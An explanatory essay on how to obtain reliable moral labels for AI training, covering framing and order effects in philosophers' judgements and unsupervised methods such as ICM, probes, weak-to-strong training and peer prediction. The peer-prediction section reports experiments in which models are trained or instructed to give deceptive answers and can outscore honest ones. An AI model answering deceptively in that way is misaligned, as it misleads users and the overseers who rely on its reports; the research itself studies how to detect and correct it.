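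Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups about equally. It also changed which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Among philosophers who first saw scenarios in which someone dies as a side effect of saving others, 62% said that killing a person as a means is worse than killing as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who first saw scenarios in which the death is the means of saving them.

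A follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested whether more favourable conditions would help. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to switch the boxcar onto a track where it would kill one person. For some participants, the other was to push a man in front of the boxcar, and for the rest it was to drop him there with a lever.

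Among those who judged pushing and switching, 24% rated them as equally good or bad when switching came first, and 45% did when pushing came first. Philosophers were about as sensitive to the order as the other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected than the others. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated both acts equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other.

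Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They typically took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a disaster, such as saving 200 of 800 people for sure or taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

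People can reasonably learn from one case before judging the next, so an order effect is not always a mistake. That explanation is less convincing for philosophers, 77% of whom already knew this kind of dilemma. Fifteen seconds is a weak test of reflection compared with discussing a case for an hour. The later study did not replicate the finding about principles. Philosophers endorsed the principle about killing as a means at nearly the same rate in either order (59% and 62%). Still, the results suggest that feeling certain, Rawls's fifth requirement, may not protect a judgement from irrelevant influences.

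### How much unreliability is too much

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral choice, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. In experiments that gave the two descriptions to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 puts the average answer under one description above about 59% of the answers under the other.

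About 85% of these measured effects came from the disease dilemma or modified versions of it. The 25 effects that did not involve risks to human lives averaged 0.43, before any correction for missing studies.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to accept without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2016) disagrees in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* In one experiment she discusses, participants rated a man's lie about a defect in the car he was selling, both when the buyer was a stranger and when the buyer was a friend. Of those who rated the lie to the stranger first, 88% thought the lie to the friend was worse, compared with 66% of those who rated the lie to the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order. The average across the experiments she reviewed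 was about 20%, so she suggests that these intuitions are roughly 80% reliable, which may be good enough.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that any one person would change. If the shares in the two groups are $p$ and $q$, the share of people who would change their answer could be anywhere from

$$|p-q| \quad \text{to} \quad \min(p+q,\ 2-p-q).$$

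For the car seller this is 22% to 46%, because people who change in opposite directions cancel out in the group totals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to test the same people under both conditions, and they did so for four types of framing effect.

The 80% figure also measures consistency, not accuracy. If 20% of yes-or-no answers depend on the wording, and both wordings are equally common, the wording alone makes 10% of answers wrong. Some of the other 80% may be wrong under both wordings. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can affect how strongly people hold an intuition even when their verdict stays the same. That matters for labels that record how wrong an act is or how much better one response is than another.

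Some uses of moral judgements can tolerate more unreliability than others. A 10% error rate might be acceptable in a dataset with many labels per scenario, but not when one person's answer decides who gets a kidney.

### Applying the conditions to a dataset

Attention checks are the easiest filter to add. They remove people who didn't read the scenario, but someone can read carefully and still judge with prejudice.

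Giving labellers more time is reasonable, but the 2015 experiment suggests that a short pause won't remove order effects. Showing each labeller the scenarios in a random order prevents any one order from skewing the whole dataset. If half the participants had seen each order of the boxcar cases, about 35% would have rated pushing and switching equally. That figure lies between the 24% and 45% found with the two orders, and it may not be closer to the correct answer than either.

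Labellers also need the relevant facts, because people who lack a fact may each assume something different. A team can give all labellers the same background and let them answer "it depends" and say on what. Whoever writes the background can still influence the labels by choosing which facts to include.

Rawls's rule against personal gain is harder to apply. Paying a bonus for matching the majority breaks it, since labellers then profit from guessing what others will say. But a strict version would also stop people with kidney failure from judging kidney cases, although they know best what another year on dialysis is like. Rawls also wanted judges to have direct experience of the interests at stake. In the slaveholding society, the rule would exclude enslaved people as well as slaveholders, leaving the decision to people with no experience of slavery. It seems better to include people with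 different stakes and record those stakes.

### What a bare choice leaves out

Recording people's reasons can show whether a label meets any of these conditions. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 people in the United States, who explained their choices between fictional kidney patients. In one comparison, twelve people chose patient A, who had a dependent and would gain ten years of life, over patient B, who had no dependents and would gain twenty.

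One person chose A because ten more years would let a child grow up before losing a parent. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out, and chose A because A had waited longer. Both choices produce the same label. But if B had waited longer, the second person would probably have switched and the first would not, so their choices alone don't provide enough information for a model to distinguish the two rules.

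Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the patients' features. One treated having dependents as a yes-or-no question, because losing a parent is an enormous loss for a child whether or not there is a second child. Others cared about waiting time only after about five years, when they thought the risk of dying on dialysis became serious. A model that adds a fixed amount to a patient's score for every dependent and every year of waiting would misrepresent how these people judge, even if it predicted many of their choices.

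Six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their answer. The person who chose A for the child's sake added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." While explaining their reasons, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One said a patient's ability to work should not count, then started using it as a sign of quality of life.

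Asking people for their reasons can change their judgements, and the explanations they give may be incomplete. Many participants said they weighed the features against one another, but they could not give precise weights. Some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

Interviews are expensive too. Participants received at least $20 each for an interview that included three comparisons. At that rate, paying labellers to explain the 5,000 labels in the example dataset would alone cost more than $33,000, so a team would probably collect explanations only for a sample.

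### Who would count as an expert labeller

A team might hire moral philosophers, as some researchers did to relabel part of ETHICS. Tobia and colleagues (2013) point out that this helps only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are better, meaning less sensitive to irrelevant factors. In one of their scenarios, someone can save a group of captives only by personally shooting one of them. When the scenario was about "Jim", 53% of non-philosophers and 9% of philosophers said he was obliged to shoot. When it was about "you", the figures were 19% and 36%. The philosophers' answers differed from other people's, but the wording affected them too. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change of wording is irrelevant, because readers know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

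Philosophers' theories may also influence how they judge cases. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* (Baderin, 2017) argues that the public is a better source of judgements about cases because its opinions are less tied to principles. This fits Rawls's last requirement, though the public also has prejudices.

Philosophical training seems more useful for checking arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier studies in which philosophers did better than others on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating evidence. A team could therefore ask philosophers to look for missing information, inconsistent verdicts and bad reasons without letting them decide every label. For kidney cases, it could ask doctors how long each patient is likely to live, and patients what dialysis is like. None of this expertise settles how to weigh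 a year of life against a year of waiting.

Many teams select labellers by testing them on questions with known answers. This works for factual questions and for obvious moral cases, such as torturing a dog for fun. If the test includes disputed moral questions, the team selects people who already agree with whoever wrote the answers, which is the circularity that Rawls tried to avoid. In the slaveholding society, the abolitionist would have been rejected as incompetent for failing a test whose answer was that slavery is acceptable.

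## Checking labels without an answer key

A team without a trusted answer key can still check how well the labels fit together. Philosophers do this by hand in reflective equilibrium, and computer scientists have automated related ideas. Some methods use a language model to find labels that are consistent with each other, and others reward an answer for how well it helps predict other people's answers.

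### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It uses a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large amount of text but has had no training as an assistant. The model labels a dataset itself, and the developer then trains it on those labels. ICM searches for the labels with the highest score

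$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ after reading the other labelled examples, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. The last term penalises contradictions, such as labelling response A better than B and also B better than A. Without that term, the model could give every example the same label, which is easy to predict, and on preference pairs it almost always did.

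Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with claims about harmlessness. One compares honesty with lying, and another compares writing correct code with cheating on the tests that check the code. Suppose the model, given either label, assigns the other a probability of 95% if honesty and correct code are labelled harmless, 80% if lying and cheating are, and 30% if the labels are mixed. The sums of the logarithms are −0.10, −0.45 and −2.41, so ICM chooses the labels that favour honesty and correct code. The reversed labels come second because they are also coherent, and they score lower than the first set only because of what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

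No computer can try every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM approximates the best one:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one that scores highest.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows and as the search goes on.
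5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, returning to earlier labels as well as adding new ones.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 models. The last column below shows an older method that also uses no labels, contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on other labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67.0% |
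| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

The task about helpful and harmless responses is the closest to moral labelling. Its correct answers are the majority votes of four people, while its human training labels came from one person per pair. ICM's labels therefore predicted a small panel's majority vote better than the single human labels did. That is useful if the target is what people generally prefer, but it doesn't show that the model's judgments of what is harmless are more accurate than people's.

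In a larger test, a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they also depend on which kinds of response that model rates highly.

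### The preference for poems about the sun

ICM can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun", labelled that poem as better, and asked the model which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

More computing power would not have helped, because nothing in the poems or the question reveals the preference. A model that labels the poems by rhythm or imagery can be perfectly coherent. Some moral targets have the same problem. A model may know what most Americans think about eating meat, but it can't know whether a particular labeller gave up meat last year, or what the norms are in a small community that never wrote them down. The developer has to supply that information, for example through a description or some of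 the community's own labels.

Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with a written constitution. The model would label which response better follows each principle, and people would check that it understood the principles as intended. The moral content would then come from the people who wrote the principles, and coherence would help only in applying them.

### Probes for what a model treats as true

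Contrast-consistent search looks inside the model instead of asking it for labels. It gives the model each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a probability. If $p_+$ is the probe's output for the "yes" version and $p_-$ its output for the "no" version, training minimises

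$$\big(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\big)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2.$$

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second part rewards confidence, since otherwise the probe could satisfy the first part by always outputting 50%.

Truth fits this description, but so do other features. Suppose a probe for truth gives outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 on a typical claim. Its loss is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. A probe that detects whether a character in the text agrees with the claim might give 1 and 0, with a loss of zero, so minimising the loss would select that probe instead. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". When Wen and colleagues tested this method, they checked both directions against the answer key and reported the better one. A developer without a key would need another way to choose the direction, just as someone fitting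 the Dawid-Skene model has to assume that labellers do better than chance.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

ICM ignores human labels altogether. Weak-to-strong training uses flawed labels, in the hope that a capable model will learn what the labeller meant and ignore the labeller's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on half of a dataset with the correct labels, had it label the other half, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

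$$\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If these accuracies are 70%, 60% and 80%, the strong model has recovered half the gap.

The strong models, from the GPT-4 family, almost always did better than the models that labelled their data. Across 22 language datasets, the largest model recovered about 25% of the gap when the smallest one supervised it. Adding a loss term that replaces part of each weak label with the strong model's own firm answer raised this to nearly 80%. For example, suppose the weak model gives "wrong" a probability of 30% and the strong model leans towards "wrong", which is rounded to 1. If the strong model's answer has three quarters of the weight, the training target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$. On preference pairs for ChatGPT, ordinary weak-to-strong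 training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

Four of the 22 datasets were the justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism parts of ETHICS, but its plain right/wrong verdicts were not included. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with random numbers in their charts, so nobody can tell from the published results how well the method worked on moral questions. The "correct" labels in ETHICS are also crowdworkers' judgements, so recovering the whole gap would mean that the strong model predicts those judgements as well as it can, including any biases the workers share.

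The type of error mattered as much as the number of errors. The strong model could become much more accurate than its labels when Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, but it barely improved on the labels when it could easily reproduce the weak model's mistakes. In an extreme case, every prompt included the weak model's answer and asked the strong model for its own. The share of the gap recovered then fell from about 20% to almost nothing without the extra loss term, and from about 80% to 5% with it.

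The large models in the experiment were poor at imitating small models' mistakes, and got worse at it as they grew. But a model trained on human writing has read many examples of people's prejudices and may find those much easier to imitate, which is a bad sign for moral labels. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well. They also state that their plan for aligning AI assumes nobody has to settle hard questions about human values first.

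Later work by EleutherAI, a research group, found the same basic effect across 21 datasets with openly available models. Most of the group's attempts to improve it failed, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports better results on question-answering tasks when the strong model uses the weak labels selectively. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies how the gain relates to the similarity between the two models, and its datasets include ETHICS utilitarianism. The labels in that dataset are about pleasantness, so they provide little information about right and wrong.

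*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that if the weak labels are biased, ordinary training on them does not converge on the target. Adding data from another biased source generally doesn't fix this.

### Rewarding informative answers

A team without an answer key can also use incentives. Peer prediction rewards a labeller for how much her answer helps to predict another labeller's answer. If the team instead paid a bonus for matching the majority, a labeller who knew her view was unusual would earn more by hiding it.

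Suppose 80% of labellers think it is wrong for the man to read his partner's messages while she sleeps, and 20% think it acceptable. The chance that a second labeller thinks it acceptable is 40% if the first does and 15% if the first thinks it wrong. Everyone knows these figures. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the second labeller's answer given the first's report and its probability without that report.

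A woman who thinks the act acceptable is considering what to report. She expects another labeller to say "wrong" with a probability of 60%.

| Her report | Score if the other says "wrong" | Score if the other says "acceptable" | Average she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "acceptable" (honest) | $\ln(0.60/0.80) = -0.29$ | $\ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69$ | 0.10 |
| "wrong" (dishonest) | $\ln(0.85/0.80) = 0.06$ | $\ln(0.15/0.20) = -0.29$ | −0.08 |

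Suppose a labeller thinks an act is acceptable but expects that another labeller will probably disagree. If she got a bonus simply for matching the other label, she would have a 60% chance of winning it by lying and a 40% chance by telling the truth. Peer prediction instead gives little credit for a match that everyone expected and much more for an unlikely one. Under this rule she does best by giving her real opinion, and so does a labeller who thinks the act is wrong.

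This version requires someone to know how people's answers are related. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, gets that information from the labellers. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The answer earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is a geometric mean, and people earn more if their own predictions are accurate. If 25% say "acceptable" and the average prediction was 19%, that answer earns about 0.27. People usually take their own view as some evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than other people predict. That makes the honest answer the one they expect to score best.

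These rewards have a similar weakness to the probe. If every labeller answers "wrong" whenever a scenario contains a swear word, their answers predict one another perfectly and can earn more than sincere moral judgements, which match less often. The scores also stay the same if every labeller swaps "wrong" and "acceptable". Honest reporting is stable because nobody gains by lying while the others are honest, but it may not be the only stable arrangement.

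Even when the rewards work as intended, they encourage people to report what they believe, whether or not it is correct. In the slaveholding society, the nine labellers who think slavery is acceptable would do best by saying so, and the abolitionist would do best by saying "wrong". The team would get an accurate record of ten opinions, nine of them mistaken if slavery is wrong. An answer that is more common than people predicted can also be incorrect, because a prejudice can be more widespread than people think.

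### Training models with peer prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) uses peer prediction to score language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, which can be much smaller, then estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's. An answer scores well if reading it makes the other answers easier to predict.

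To test whether these scores could reverse bad training, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as better. The answers came from four copies of the model, one instructed to deceive. The scoring model had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

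A small scoring model was an advantage in several of Qiu and colleagues' tests. They compare it to a juror who can't solve the case alone and so depends on the witness. An honest account helps this juror more than it would help one who could solve the case alone, and a deceptive account does more damage. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

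The questions all had checkable answers, and the results varied by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deception is harder to detect outside science and mathematics because participants there start from more varied assumptions. Their main proof assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how answers are related. A further proof allows different beliefs if the groups of participants and scoring models are large and varied. People with different moral outlooks don't share the same beliefs, so a team would have to rely on the further proof.

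Who is in the majority also matters. In one test with four participants, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once half the group was deceptive. Using a much smaller scoring model reduced this problem, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Moral prejudice is a harder case than deception because the people who share it are reporting honestly.

### When another feature is more prominent than truth

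In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that researchers have tested unsupervised elicitation methods on data that are too convenient. In the usual datasets, truth is the most prominent difference between examples, true and false claims are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack each of these properties.

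They tested contrast-consistent search and other probes on Llama 3.1 models. They also tested bootstrapped prompting, a method related to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model labels examples and then uses those labels to guide the next round. They trained another probe on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would also work on hard ones.

In one test, the methods had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. Adding a sentence saying that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most prominent feature to the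 model.

Another test used political statements from a fact-checking site. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for whether it leaned left or right, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about it. When the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method still matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes, each based on one of the main ways the model's internal activity varied. Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, all the methods except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

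Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had both sets of labels. A developer who used the same methods to find wrong acts might instead get labels that track whether an act is illegal, disgusting or associated with a political party. Those labels would be coherent, and many would be correct, since cruel acts are often also illegal and disgusting. The mistakes would appear where wrongness and the tracked feature don't coincide, as with a cruel act that is legal.

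Unbalanced data caused further problems. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, and tested whether they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. Random guessing would get half of these comparisons right. The probe trained on easy questions got 87% right with the larger Llama model and 67% with the smaller one. No other method got more than 75% right. Moral datasets can be just as unbalanced, because most of what people do is acceptable.

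Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes, and combining unlabelled data with easy labelled questions. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. They did not test ICM, any method that retrains the whole model, or weak-to-strong training.

### Mixing maths with political claims

In the test most relevant to moral labels, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims that have no objectively correct label, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental part of personal liberty. In their view, a good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect solutions very low scores and political claims scores in between.

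They measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 V_M}{\tfrac12 V_M + \tfrac12 V_P + \tfrac14(\mu_M - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $V_M$ and $V_P$ are the variances of the scores for the maths and political claims, and $\mu_M$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If the political claims all score close to the maths average, the result is near 100%. If both kinds of claim have the same spread and average, it is 50%.

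Every method that didn't use an answer key scored below 60%, including some that ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. If the averages are equal, a score of 60% means the political scores are about 82% as spread out as the maths scores. These methods would therefore label some political claims true and others false about as firmly as they label arithmetic.

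For some methods, the low figure has another cause. Contrast-consistent search separated the maths from the politics and gave each its own range of scores. A gap between the two average scores lowers relative confidence even if the political scores hardly vary. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that the large difference between the two kinds of text encouraged this separation. The result shows that none of the methods behaved as intended, but it doesn't show that they were all overconfident in the same way.

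Whether a method should give intermediate scores also depends on the target. A developer who wants to know what most Texans think about guns should welcome a confident answer if Texans mostly agree. Some moral claims, such as that torturing a dog for fun is wrong, deserve confidence under almost any target. But if a method gives the same confidence to that claim and to one about gun rights, users can't tell which answers are disputed.

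### How a prejudice can be coherent

Suppose a developer in the slaveholding society trains a language model on everything its free citizens have written, then runs ICM on the 50 scenarios about slavery. The citizens believe that owning people is acceptable, returning a runaway is right and helping one escape is wrong. These labels don't contradict one another, and the model can easily predict each from the rest. If it gives each label a probability of 95%, the logarithms of these probabilities sum to $50 \ln 0.95 \approx -2.6$. The abolitionist's labels are just as consistent, but the training data contains few texts that defend them. If the model gives each of those labels 60%, the sum is about −25.5, so ICM chooses the citizens' labels.

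Probes and weak-to-strong training would have similar trouble. A probe could find the difference between what citizens praise and what they condemn, instead of the difference between right and wrong. A strong model trained on the citizens' labels would have no basis for separating the mistakes about slavery from the correct labels, since the mistakes follow a simple pattern that it already learned well from its pretraining text.

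The proof that labels alone cannot reveal a shared bias does not strictly apply to ICM, because a pretrained model adds information from outside the labels. If the model was also trained on the writings of abolitionists, accounts by enslaved people and the laws of other countries, ICM may produce different labels. This can be an advantage over relying on ten local labellers. But the added information comes from what people wrote, so the model will treat a prejudice that runs through nearly all of that writing as common sense.

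A stronger rule about contradictions could expose the prejudice. For example, the rule could say that if it is wrong to enslave a citizen, it is wrong to enslave anyone. But that is itself a moral principle, and a defender of slavery would reject it. ICM's own rules, such as that A cannot be both better and worse than B, avoid this objection because they assume nothing about morality, but for the same reason they cannot catch this kind of mistake.

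### When model and human answer keys diverge

When a model's labels differ from the ones people wrote, a developer has to decide what the difference means. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) examines this problem using MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, a professional philosopher wrote a list of criteria that a good analysis should meet. Leading models had met only about 60–75% of these criteria, which seemed to show that they reason poorly about morality.

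Zhu and Lazar gave models the same task as the philosophers, which was to write lists of criteria. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models contained 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' points. Across 11 models, the researchers counted 5,748 points that only the model made and 2,542 that only the philosopher made.

Zhu and Lazar then asked GPT-5.4 to check the philosophers' criteria against MoReBench's rule that each should reflect what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 proposed rewriting those that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested, at least in structured dilemmas.

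The results support part of this. Leaving a point out of one answer doesn't show that a model can't produce it. But four small models' lists contained 81.2–86.2% of the philosophers' points, and Mistral 7B, released in 2023, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either most of these points are easy to think of or the model that compared the lists matched points too loosely. Many of the models' extra points are also about how to present an analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more points of their own than the models did (917, compared with 878).

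Scores could rise after the rewriting even if the original criteria were sound, because general criteria are easier to meet. Suppose a philosopher requires a response to explain that reading a partner's messages betrays her trust even if she never finds out. The rewritten criterion might require only that the response consider trust. A response that says trust matters only if she finds out would fail the original criterion but pass the new one, even though it contradicts the philosopher's moral point. Language models also did the comparing, rewriting and scoring, so they may have favoured what models tend to say.

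What a developer should do depends on the kind of divergence:

| Divergence | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| One key includes a point that the other lacks | Show the point to people who wrote neither key, without saying where it came from, and add it if they accept it |
| Both make the point, but one is stricter | Ask the author of the stricter version what the extra requirement is for, and test it on responses that pass only the looser version |
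| The keys give opposite verdicts | Look for a factual disagreement or a misreading, then go back to the chosen target |

Zhu and Lazar's comparison covers missing points and differences in strictness, but it has no category for contradictions between the two keys, so it doesn't show how often they occur. If the target is a moral fact, neither key has special authority, and the developer can record the question as disputed and keep both sides' reasons. Asking more models to vote would add little, since the nine models in the earlier test were worth only about two independent votes.
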